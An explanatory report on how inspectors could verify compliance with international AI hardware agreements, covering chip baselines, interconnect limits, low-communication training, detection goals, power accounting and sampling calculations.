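# Inspections for continuing compliance with AI hardware agreements: after changes, at random and on challenge

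## What hardware agreements are and why they need repeated inspection

A hardware agreement is a commitment about a party's AI chips: how many it may hold, of what type, where it keeps them, how it connects them to one another, or how it protects them against tampering. Two states might make such an agreement, or a company might make one with a regulator. No treaty of this kind appears to be in force, so the evidence on how inspectors would check compliance comes from proposals, a few small technical tests, game theory, and the record of nuclear, chemical and conventional arms control.

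An AI chip is a processor that developers use to train large AI models (do the long computation that produces them) or to run them (use the finished models to answer users). Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. Data centres hold thousands of them in racks, with the power, cooling and cabling they need. A pod is a group of AI chips with fast links to one another and restricted links to everything else.

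An invented site illustrates these terms and provides numbers for calculations. It holds 102,400 AI chips in 800 pods of 128, and it is one of 40 declared sites, meaning data centres that the inspected party has reported under an agreement that is also invented. None of the numbers come from a real data centre. One pod is an eighth of one per cent of the site, so a cheat who tampers with a single pod leaves the other 799 as the inspectors last saw them.

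### Why the proposals regulate hardware

Chips are physical objects, so they are easier to control than trained models and code, which anyone who has them can copy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives several reasons to regulate chips. Training the most capable models takes a huge amount of computation, which has doubled about every six months for a decade. The machines that supply it fill large buildings, which outsiders can find. Governments can withhold chips, unlike algorithms, and inspectors can count them and measure how many operations they perform per second. The supply chain also depends on few companies, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips.

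Public data partly support the claim about counting. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them, about 78%, to the companies that own them, but the facilities it could identify house only about three million, or 15%. It is evidently much easier to learn who bought a chip than which building it is in. Epoch had to rely on permits, company documents and satellite images, so an agreement that required parties to declare their sites should do better.

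Limits on hardware are also only a stand-in for limits on what AI systems can do, which is what governments would really want. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants an international agreement to restrain AI, acknowledges this in the *Summary* of its technical work on verification, which describes training compute as a useful but imperfect proxy for capability. The *Summary* also warns that closely monitoring large data centres gives cheats a reason to spread a training run over many small ones. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that developers can also rent capacity in another country. Inspectors at declared sites can't address either problem, because both involve computing outside the sites being monitored.

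The rules come in three kinds. The first limits the number and location of chips. The example site might be allowed at most 102,400, none of which may leave the building without notice. Inspectors check this by reading the chips' identifiers and comparing them with the declared inventory, which is the first task that *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists for visits to data centres. The second kind governs wiring. An interconnect limit, for instance, caps the data rate between pods at a level that makes large training runs very slow but still lets the site serve users. The third kind protects against tampering. For example, every server cabinet might carry a numbered seal, and nobody may open a cabinet without telling the inspectors.

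### What one inspection leaves open

The first inspection of a site produces a baseline, the verified record of its hardware. The record is accurate that day, but a week later staff can remove a rack, fit faster cables between two pods, or cut a seal and close the cabinet again.

AI chips are compact and inconspicuous enough for smugglers to move in large numbers when there is money in it. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites one estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, against US export controls. That would be enough to fill the example site four times over. The estimate covers trade across borders, not removals from a building that inspectors had already visited.

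Seals are a clear example of why inspectors need to return. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, uses seals with unique identifiers that show whether anyone has opened a container, and Wasil and colleagues regard them as the most significant precedent for inspecting hardware in detail. These seals record tampering but don't prevent it, so they are useful only if an inspector comes back to check them.

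Data centres also change for legitimate reasons. Technicians replace failed chips, and operators rearrange equipment when customers leave. The baseline would therefore become outdated even at a compliant site, and an inspector returning after a long absence would find many differences, with no easy way to tell which were legitimate.

Remote checks can estimate a chip's location, but not precisely enough to replace inspections. A chip can exchange messages with several servers at known places, and the delays show roughly where it is. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That may be enough to show that a chip is in the wrong country, but it cannot show which building or pod the chip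 is in. MIRI adds that a well-resourced attacker could extract the secret key that identifies a present-day chip and use it to fake the location.

Verification instruments may improve. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, including building and installing special-purpose verification hardware. But the expert estimates that the UN board collected on verification hardware built into chips ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

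By contrast, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of the options, rates periodic or surprise visits by inspectors "currently deployable", though they take labour and leave gaps between visits. The rating rests on earlier papers and on precedents such as the IAEA, since nobody has run an inspection regime for AI chips. The review also cites Brundage and colleagues, who propose four levels of assurance for AI audits and do not think the highest is feasible yet. That level is designed to catch active deception, and combines short-notice visits with destructive testing of sample hardware and continuous monitoring. Visits to count chips are easy enough to organise, but it is much less certain that they would catch a government that had prepared for them.

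### The questions a returning inspector can answer

A reconfiguration-triggered inspection checks whether a change at a site matches what the operator declared. A reconfiguration is any change to a site's chips, wiring, seals or layout that makes the baseline out of date. Suppose the operator of the example site reports that it has replaced the chips in 20 pods with a newer model. Inspectors then visit, compare what they find with the declaration, and update the baseline. The weakness of this type of inspection is that it happens only if the operator reports the change.

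A random inspection checks whether anything undeclared has changed at a declared site. A draw by lot sets the time of the visit, and often which of the 40 sites the inspectors go to. The operator learns of the visit only shortly beforehand, so someone who has quietly fitted fast cables between two pods cannot count on having time to remove them. But the draw includes only sites that the inspected party has declared.

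A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a named place, declared or not, that another party requests because it suspects a violation. The suspicion might come from a satellite image of heavy cooling equipment on an undeclared warehouse, or from an employee who reports crates leaving at night. The idea comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention. For AI agreements, its main use may be at undeclared sites, and *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) ranks the detection of undeclared facilities, or "dark compute", as a critical challenge. However, someone must first have a lead. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that the search for hidden capacity becomes intractable as the size limit falls, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings and there are far more buildings to consider.

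Not all writers classify inspections this way. Wasil and colleagues distinguish periodic inspections, continuous monitoring and challenge inspections, while *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* groups periodic and surprise visits together. There is good reason to separate periodic from surprise visits, because an operator who knows that inspectors come every March can have the site in order by then. Scheduled visits are useful for upkeep, such as replacing worn seals and reconciling records, and they will catch carelessness, but they are poor at catching operators who plan around them.

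Continuous monitoring means using cameras, seals, meters or resident staff to watch a site between visits. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), propose that the parties jointly watch the entrances that chips pass through, and that inspectors install cameras pointed at the chips, to show that nobody removes, adds or modifies any. They think jointly watching the entrances is feasible in under two years, largely because data centres already have fences and cameras. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by researchers, goes further and would require parties to accept continuous on-site verification of all chip use at declared sites. It cites as a precedent American slaughterhouses, which may operate only when federal inspectors are present.

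Monitoring on this scale would reduce the need for visits but not remove it, because the cameras and seals also need to be inspected. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes tamper-evident cameras that inspectors check on site. It also proposes that inspectors confirm that a declared data centre has no hidden rooms containing more chips, which a camera pointed at the known racks would not detect.

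### The legal and diplomatic position at the end of 2026

The published terms of the arrangements that governments and AI companies announced in autumn 2026 give no one the right to enter a data centre and count chips. No official proposal for such a right appears in news coverage up to early December.

The most prominent arrangement is between the United States and China. After a summit in Washington in September, the two governments announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was to meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. Treasury Secretary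 Scott Bessent later added the sharing of testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Analysts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected notification of incidents at most, for example when an autonomous AI agent breaks into computers in the other country. Such a channel needs telephones and a threshold for using them, but not inspectors.

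President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In a speech there, Trump opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and anything that might control or restrain it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. A day later, in Washington, he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody gave details of what these would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The two statements are compatible if Trump objects to worldwide bodies but not to a bilateral deal. The one concrete point to emerge, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), concerns human involvement in military decisions, not counting hardware. The Straits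 Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists AI chips and export controls among the big unresolved disputes.

In the United States, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a voluntary, one-page text. Each company is to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor, and a board committee to review the audits. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. At a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*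 (2026) describes their task as monitoring "model safety". So the auditors will check whether a company's controls would detect a misbehaving model. They have no baseline record of chips to check against, and they are hired by the company they audit.

Illinois is to require annual audits of large AI developers from 2028. A legal duty is firmer than voluntary publication, but developers will know the audit schedule. The audits will also examine the developers themselves, whose models may well run on chips in buildings that someone else owns.

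Rules on AI hardware are appearing in trade law, and the United States already checks exported chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports new licences and customer checks for data centres abroad. It also reports a statement by Malaysia's trade minister that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. Such disclosures would give inspectors a declaration to check, but they would also need permission to enter the data centres and check it.

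That permission has tended to come late. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control during the Cold War, that the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other remote monitoring, and that the IAEA did not settle its model inspection agreement until thirteen years after its founding. The paper therefore proposes only trial visits, limited to the largest AI clusters, where inspectors might check a few randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the remote monitoring.

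## Writing a hardware rule that an inspector can check

Suppose two governments agree to stop training large new AI models but to keep using the ones they have. An inspector cannot check this by looking at a chip, because the same chips are used for both. Reading the software would show what the chips are doing, but operators closely guard their code, data and finished models. So the agreement needs a second rule, about something an inspector can see or measure, that makes training large new models impractical without hindering the use of existing ones.

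The interconnect limit is a good example, because researchers have calculated where to set it and tried it on real chips. If the rule is "No pod may exchange more than 1 megabit per second with anything outside it", an inspector can trace and test the cables and switches without learning what the chips are computing. "No pod may take part in a large training run" is instead a rule about what the chips are used for.

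### Why training needs more traffic than serving users

A language model consists of billions of numbers called parameters. To train one on thousands of chips, developers usually divide the chips into groups, put a copy of the model on each group, and give each copy different text. After every batch of text, each group calculates how each parameter should change. These proposed changes, called gradients, take up about as much space as the model. The groups have to average them before starting the next batch so that the copies stay identical.

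Serving users, which engineers call inference, involves no such exchange. Each pod receives questions and returns answers as tokens, without using the copies of the model in other pods. Inference also doesn't need many chips. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) estimates that a handful of racks could hold eight copies of a trillion-parameter model and answer users quickly.

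Measurements mostly support this. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (2026) held computing speed fixed and varied the network. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 128 chips slowed sharply once bandwidth fell below 200 gigabits per second (Gb/s). Bandwidth made little difference to a small model serving users on eight chips. The exception was a training run on 4,096 chips, which hardly slowed. But the study tested speeds typical of data centres, and 1 megabit per second (Mb/s) is 200,000 times slower than 200 Gb/s.

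### The arithmetic behind a limit of 1 Mb/s

Scher and Thiergart work out an illustrative limit in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They use Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters that Meta trained mostly in groups of 128 H100 chips, and they take 128 as the pod size. (Capital B stands for bytes below and small b for bits; a byte is eight bits.)

They start with ordinary training. Each gradient takes two bytes, so a pod must send about 810 GB after every batch and receive as much back. A pod's share of a batch is 131,072 tokens, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and each chip achieves about 400 trillion operations per second. The time per batch is therefore

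(6 × 131,072 × 405 billion) ÷ (128 × 400 trillion) ≈ 6.2 seconds,

and 810 GB every 6.2 seconds is about 131 GB/s in each direction.

The number of parameters appears in both the data to be sent and the computing time, so it cancels out. What remains is

traffic = b × F ÷ (6 × T),

where b is the number of bytes sent per parameter, F is the pod's speed in operations per second and T is the number of tokens the pod processes between exchanges. A cheat who wants to train over a slow link therefore has two options: send fewer bytes per parameter, or exchange less often.

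Scher and Thiergart estimate the bandwidth a 128-chip pod needs for inference by scaling up Meta's figure of 5,000 incoming tokens per second on 16 chips, which gives 40,000 tokens per second. Each token takes 17 bits, enough to identify any token in the model's vocabulary, so the pod needs 85 KB/s. Ordinary training needs about 1.5 million times as much.

A cheater wouldn't use ordinary training, though. In DiLoCo, a method for training over slow links, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging the accumulated changes. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that this cuts the number of exchanges roughly in proportion to the number of steps between them, but the groups' work combines less well. The changes can also be compressed before sending. Scher and Thiergart assume that each technique cuts traffic a hundredfold,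 or 10,000-fold together, which brings it down to 13.1 MB/s.

The limit has to lie between the 85 KB/s that inference needs and the 13.1 MB/s that even this frugal kind of training needs. The proposed limit of 1 Mb/s, or 125 KB/s, would make such training about 100 times slower, but it is only about one and a half times what inference needs. Loading the full model into a pod at that speed would take about 75 days, so operators would need permission to lift the limit briefly.

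Developers can also split a model by layers, so that each pod holds some of the layers and passes its intermediate results to the next pod. This needs far less traffic than exchanging gradients. Scher and Thiergart calculate that under their limit a chain of 128 pods would process 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 if compression raised the rate a hundredfold. By comparison, Meta's run processed about 2.6 million tokens per second.

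These estimates are all illustrative, as Scher and Thiergart say. The largest source of error in the inference estimate is the extrapolation from 16 chips to 128, and in the training estimate it is the assumed saving of 10,000.

### From the fixed set to a rule for the example site

Kulp and colleagues (2024) proposed this idea and called it a "fixed set". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how it would work. Each chip would be authorised to connect at high speed only to the other chips in its pod, and would stop working if it detected tampering or an extra chip. This requires chips that support these functions. It also makes repairs awkward, because chips in large clusters fail fairly often and someone has to authorise each replacement.

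Scher and Thiergart's version puts the limit in the networking equipment instead, so it suits chips already in use. They imagine a device with a physical switch that allows either about 1 Mb/s or the normal 400 Gb/s. But inspectors must enter the building, because staff could replace the device or run a cable around it. Ordinary network cables can't serve as the limit because they carry at least 1 Gb/s. A hidden radio transmitter with the speed of a 5G phone might also be enough for a pod to join a training run, so they suggest a metal enclosure around each pod to block signals.

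For the example site, the rule might read as follows:

- Each of the 800 pods has one external connection, which passes through a sealed limiter of an approved type.
- The limiter passes no more than 1 Mb/s in each direction, except during declared periods for loading models.
- No other cable or transmitter connects a pod to anything outside it.

An inspector can check the seal number, send test data through the limiter and time it, and follow every cable that leaves the pod. The third clause matters most and is the hardest to check, because the inspector must show that there are no undeclared cables. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that a few compromised devices could serve as a bridge between pods and carry averaged gradients for all the chips behind them. A cheater would need only one undeclared cable per pod and could leave all 102,400 chips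 unaltered.

### A small test in 2026

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tried the idea on two servers, each with two A100 chips, joined by a single 100 Gb/s link. Scher supervised the project, so it isn't an independent check of his proposal.

They trained two language models across the servers, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 3.7 billion. For comparison, they ran inference on a 70-billion-parameter text model, an image generator and a short-video generator. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model again with DiLoCo, exchanging changes only every 500 steps.

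| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | about 2–3 GB/s |
| DiLoCo training | almost none, with spikes of 150–200 MB/s |
| Text inference | about 10 KB/s on average |
| Image inference | peaks of about 700 KB/s |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin settled on a limit of 1 megabyte per second, eight times Scher and Thiergart's limit of 1 megabit per second. They report that enforcing it as a hard limit would stop the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. The limit did catch the DiLoCo run when used as an alarm threshold, even though DiLoCo had cut total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. Loading a model also exceeded the limit, as expected.

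Image traffic peaked at 700 KB/s, more than five times the tighter limit of 125 KB/s. It may be a problem for the looser limit too. The test used four chips, and if traffic grew in proportion, a pod of 128 would peak at over 20 MB/s, which is more than Scher and Thiergart's figure for frugal training. Bursts would partly even out in a large pod, and operators could compress images more, but this rough calculation suggests that one limit won't suit every pod. Scher and Thiergart foresaw the problem and suggested restricting many pods to text and monitoring the others more closely.

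Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their set-up bore little resemblance to a real inspection. Their monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines, so an operator could easily falsify the readings. It recorded traffic every 15 seconds, so a cheat could send data between readings until a second alarm went off at more than 2 GB in an hour. It monitored only the main network port and the connections inside each server. The models were small, and the test left out the experimental work that takes up much of the chip time in real use. A hard limit would remove the problem with the 15-second readings, and they mention a parallel prototype by Amodo that enforces limits with separate network processors. But they report no test of the physical half of the rule, which covers sealed limiters and the absence of stray cables.

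### Training with less communication

DiLoCo is improving, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that fixed sets may quickly lose their value as a result. Both large and small companies are working on DiLoCo. For example, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) comes from Google DeepMind and Google Research.

The most useful example is a 72-billion-parameter model that a loose group of contributors, rewarded for the computing power they supplied, trained over ordinary internet connections (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). Participants exchanged changes to the model every 30 steps and sent only one value in 64, at 14 bits each. On several standard tests, the model scored about as well as Llama 2 70B, an older model of similar size that Meta trained in a data centre.

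Those settings use about 0.22 bits per parameter, against the 16 bits in Scher and Thiergart's calculation. Combined with the 30 steps, this cuts what each participant sends by a factor of about 2,200. That is less than the assumed factor of 10,000, so the assumption was still cautious in March 2026. A pod of 128 H100s using the same settings would have to send about 60 MB/s. A limit of 1 MB/s would slow it by a factor of 60, and a limit of 1 Mb/s by a factor of nearly 500.

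But a cheat could try combining the heavy compression of *Covenant-72B* with the 500 steps of the DiLoCo test. If the two worked together, the pod would need only about 3.6 MB/s, and 1 MB/s would slow training less than fourfold. The same compression would have shrunk the 100 GB in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's DiLoCo run to between 0.7 and 1.4 GB, depending on how precisely they stored the numbers. A cheat could send that slowly enough to avoid setting off either alarm. None of these sources reports such a run, and the model might turn out worse. Still, the looser limit looks unsafe, because both methods already exist separately.

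Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates how much effective computation is lost when groups exchange infrequently. In his simulator, a 250-billion-parameter model loses about 9% when groups exchange every 50 steps, and the same formula gives a loss of about 13% at every 500 steps. Averaging many copies that have learned from different data causes the larger loss, leaving between 15% and 90% of the computation useful in the runs he models. He also finds that training over 100 Mb/s internet links costs about three times as much as training in one place, which he doesn't consider a serious obstacle. That speed is 100 times the tighter limit, so his result supports setting the limit far below ordinary internet speeds rather than abandoning it.

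A change in training methods would be harder to deal with. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Most of that work is inference, which the limit deliberately allows. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether an interconnect limit would hinder reinforcement learning. Scher and Thiergart make a similar point about models that generate text for other models to train on. If the dangerous part of training moved inside the pods, the agreement would fail even if inspectors found every limiter in place.

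### How large a violation, and how soon

A rule also needs a detection goal that states how large a violation inspectors must catch and how quickly. Without one, nobody can say whether four visits a year are enough. For decades, the IAEA has used a number for each.

The first is the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a bomb. It is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. The second is the timeliness goal, which is how quickly inspectors aim to detect a theft. It depends on how long it would take to turn the material into a weapon, because inspectors need to find the theft before the weapon is finished. The goal is one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is ready to use, three months if the material is in spent reactor fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

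For AI, the counterpart of the bomb is a training run larger than the rules allow. The size of a run is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic steps of arithmetic. Rahman lists several thresholds from laws and proposals. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a Californian law applies above 10^26, and Scher and colleagues (2025) proposed an international ban above 10^24. At 400 trillion operations per second, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP in a day, so a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 289,000 chip-days. The table shows how long a cheat at the example site would need to complete a forbidden run after restoring the fast links between pods, if no computation were wasted.

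| Size of run | 1 pod | 20 pods | 100 pods | All 800 pods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 226 days | 11 days | 2.3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.2 years | 113 days | 23 days | 2.8 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 62 years | 3.1 years | 226 days | 28 days |

As the first column shows, a single pod of 128 chips can complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in under eight months without sending anything outside the pod, so an interconnect limit that allows pods of this size can't enforce a ban on such runs. A pod of 16 chips would need about five years, but it would serve large models less efficiently. The limit is more useful at 10^25 FLOP, where a 128-chip pod would need over six years.

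The nuclear case involves a fixed amount, eight kilograms of plutonium, but a cheat with AI chips can use fewer chips for longer or more chips for less time. A goal for 10^25 FLOP might therefore require inspectors to discover fast links among 20 or more pods (2.5% of the site) within 90 days, which would leave about three weeks to respond before the run finished. A cheat who linked 100 pods would finish in 23 days, so larger violations need shorter deadlines. They are also easier to find, because an inspector is more likely to pick a pod that is in breach. A run on the whole site would take less than three days, so visits would be too slow and only continuous monitoring could help.

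The count of 20 should cover all 40 declared sites together. With low-communication training, a cheat could tamper with one pod at each of 20 sites and link them over the internet without any single site looking suspicious.

Someone could even cheat without tampering with the limiters, and inspectors would find no breach of the hardware rule. If the limit slows training a hundredfold, all 800 pods working together would finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 280 days, or several times longer if averaging so many copies of the model wasted as much computation as in Rahman's worst cases. To rule this out, an agreement needs a lower limit, fewer chips per site or a record of each pod's traffic over time.

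### Why the numbers need an expiry date

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a model of a given ability. Suppose, for illustration, that the amount halves every year. A model that took 10^25 FLOP when the parties signed would then take half as much a year later, so 20 pods could train it in 57 days, or 10 pods in 113. A cheat could use fewer pods, which lowers the significant quantity, or finish sooner, which leaves inspectors less time to detect the run, or do some of both. At that rate, about four months after signing, a 20-pod run would start to finish before the 90-day deadline.

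New chips have the same effect on the deadline. If the operator replaces the chips in 20 pods with a model twice as fast, which the agreement may well permit, those pods will finish any run in half the time.

Improvements in low-communication training are a reason to lower the interconnect limit, while faster inference is a reason to raise it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a modern 72-chip server answering users with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, might need 1.4 MB/s, which is more than their own limit and 11 times Scher and Thiergart's. Compressing the text would reduce the bandwidth that inference needs, since Scher and Thiergart think tokens could probably shrink from 17 bits to less than one. They also expect a gap between the bandwidth needs of training and inference to remain, though the particular limit may have to change. Their forecast seems plausible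 for the kind of training they analyse, but a treaty shouldn't depend on it for ten years.

The principle should go in the main text, and the pod size, data rate, significant quantity and deadlines in a technical annex with a fixed revision date. A year between revisions is probably too long for the deadlines, given how quickly the illustrative one goes out of date, but it may be short enough for the pod size, which is expensive to change. If the parties miss a revision date, the old numbers should stay in force, because otherwise a party could escape the limit by delaying the talks.

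## The first inspection and how many chips to check on each visit

Inspectors compare a site with its baseline on every later visit, so a mistake in the baseline can hide a violation for years. Suppose the example site has 2,000 undeclared chips in a storeroom on the first day, and nobody finds them. Later inspectors may miss them too, because they will be looking for changes and the storeroom won't have changed.

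Several proposals describe parts of a first inspection, mostly borrowed from nuclear arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists the nuclear methods that would suit data centres: reports of the number of chips, checks that the building matches its declared design, searches for undeclared items, inspections for tampering or removal, and video cameras.

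### The declaration and the building

The operator first declares what hardware it has. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would give parties 120 days to submit a register of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The register would list the chips' location, type, number, connections and, where available, serial numbers. Parties would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. For the example site, the register would have 102,400 lines, and it should come with floor plans and a wiring diagram. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed to exchange coordinates and site diagrams under START I, their 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons.

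A declaration doesn't prove what hardware an operator has, but it commits the operator to details that inspectors can check. Under the draft treaty, broken chips count as working ones until the treaty body has certified their destruction, so an operator couldn't excuse an empty slot by saying that the chip had failed and been scrapped. The main risk is that the operator leaves something out, which inspectors can't detect from the declaration alone.

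So inspectors next walk through the building with the plans. They measure rooms, compare inside and outside dimensions, and follow power lines and cooling pipes to see where they end. A thick pipe that disappears into a wall with no room behind it on the plan needs explaining. The walk shows that the visible building matches the drawings, though the operator may have drawn the plans to match a false wall. Rooms full of ordinary computers make the job harder, which is one reason to keep AI chips apart from unrelated equipment, as the draft treaty asks parties to try to do. (If they can't, the operator may want to cover that equipment.)

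### Counting chips and reading their identifiers

AI servers commonly hold eight chips each, so the example site would have 12,800 servers. Inspectors can count the servers by eye, but a case might be empty or contain a different chip, so they also need to open some. The count is then good evidence of how many chips the declared rooms contain.

An identifier shows whether a chip is the one in the register. Shavit (2023) explains in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that manufacturers often burn a serial number into the chip, which inspectors can read from the chip itself or through software. A match suggests that the operator hasn't sold the chip and put another in its place. However, Scher and Thiergart warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a determined cheat can defeat basic serial numbers. Someone could copy a number onto another chip's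 casing, or alter the server's software to report the number the inspector expects. Comparing the lists from all 40 sites would expose a copied number only if the original chip were also at a declared site.

A stronger test is attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key to answer a question that the inspector has just made up. In a conference talk, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) notes that existing chips can prove in this way that they are genuine and have the latest security updates. But the answer could come from a genuine chip in another building, so the inspector should first disconnect the server from the network. A thief who has extracted the key could also answer correctly. Scher and Thiergart therefore estimate that identities robust enough for a treaty are one to three years away and might require new or modified chips. Tiny manufacturing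 differences could also serve as a chip's fingerprint, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the security and feasibility of this method need more research.

### Tracing cables and measuring power

Tracing the cables and testing the limiters shows how the operator has connected the pods that day. If a fast cable is lying unplugged under the floor, the operator could connect it the next day, so inspectors should remove spare cables or record them in the baseline.

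Network taps, devices that copy some of the data passing through a connection, could help between visits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes tamper-evident taps that log random samples of traffic. Installing them between servers is easier than installing them between individual chips, because the data rates are lower and the equipment is more modular, but taps between servers reveal less about what each chip is doing. Taps also miss any data sent over cables that bypass them, so someone still has to trace the cables.

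Inspectors can check the count without opening servers by comparing the electricity the declared chips should use with meter readings from the grid connection and any generators. Scher and Thiergart put the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts (MW), or 1.3 kilowatts each with the supporting equipment. If the example site used H100s, it would draw about 133 MW at full load. A hidden hall of 10,000 chips would add 13 MW, which should be noticeable. But 512 missing chips would reduce the total by only 0.7 MW, or half a per cent, and ordinary changes in workload could easily hide that.

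Power accounting also works poorly where the operator has mixed old and new chips. If a newer chip uses 2 kilowatts, two of them draw about as much as three H100s, so the same reading fits many combinations. Computing per watt also improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year, according to figures that Scher and Thiergart cite. An operator could therefore replace declared chips with fewer, more efficient ones and gain computing power without using more electricity. Scher and Thiergart rate power accounting as only moderately feasible and one to two years away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that inspectors can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, by power readings alone, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

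### Seals, cameras and signatures

Once inspectors have checked a cabinet, they seal it. They should also seal the limiters, the covers over cable routes and the doors of empty rooms. An intact seal is evidence that nobody has opened the cabinet since, but it doesn't show what was inside when they sealed it. If inspectors seal 800 pods after opening servers in only 50, they will have sealed 750 without examining their contents.

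Cameras can show what seals can't, such as people carrying equipment through a corridor. They miss whatever is out of view, and an operator who controls the video feed could replay old footage. Aarne suggests combining chip attestation with tamper-evident cameras and verifiable access controls so that outsiders could verify the state of a whole data centre. He says much of the technology exists, but only as a patchwork, and governments can't make agreements about it without precise standards.

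Finally, both sides sign the baseline and keep a copy, so that neither can later dispute what was there. The document should state which items inspectors examined, which they sampled and which they accepted on the operator's word. Otherwise a signed list of 102,400 chips will look like a full count even if inspectors opened only a few hundred servers. The baseline should also state when each entry expires. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that findings from audits of AI companies state the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when those no longer hold. In a hardware baseline, the entry for a pod might lapse as soon as someone breaks the pod's seal.

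### Calculating the size of a sample

If reading an identifier took one minute, a team of 20 would need almost eleven eight-hour days to read all 102,400. That may be worth doing once, for the baseline, but hardly on every visit. Arms control inspectors have long worked with small, tightly defined tasks. Wasil and colleagues describe how New START, an American–Russian treaty on nuclear weapons, allowed 18 inspections a year for tasks such as confirming the number of warheads on a missile. They see this as a suggestive precedent for data centres.

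The size of the sample depends on how large a violation the inspectors want to catch. Suppose a site has N items, of which the operator has altered D, and an inspector picks n at random. The inspector misses the violation if all n come from the N − D unaltered items. The probability of this is

P(miss) = C(N − D, n) ÷ C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the hypergeometric formula, which applies when nobody checks the same item twice. To find the sample needed for an accepted chance of a miss, β, there is a good approximation:

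n ≈ (1 − β^(1/D)) × (N − (D − 1)/2).

If 40 of the 800 pods at the example site have been rewired and the required detection probability is 95%, β is 0.05. The first bracket is then 0.0722 and the second is 780.5, and their product is 56.3. Inspectors therefore need to check 57 pods, or about 7% of the site.

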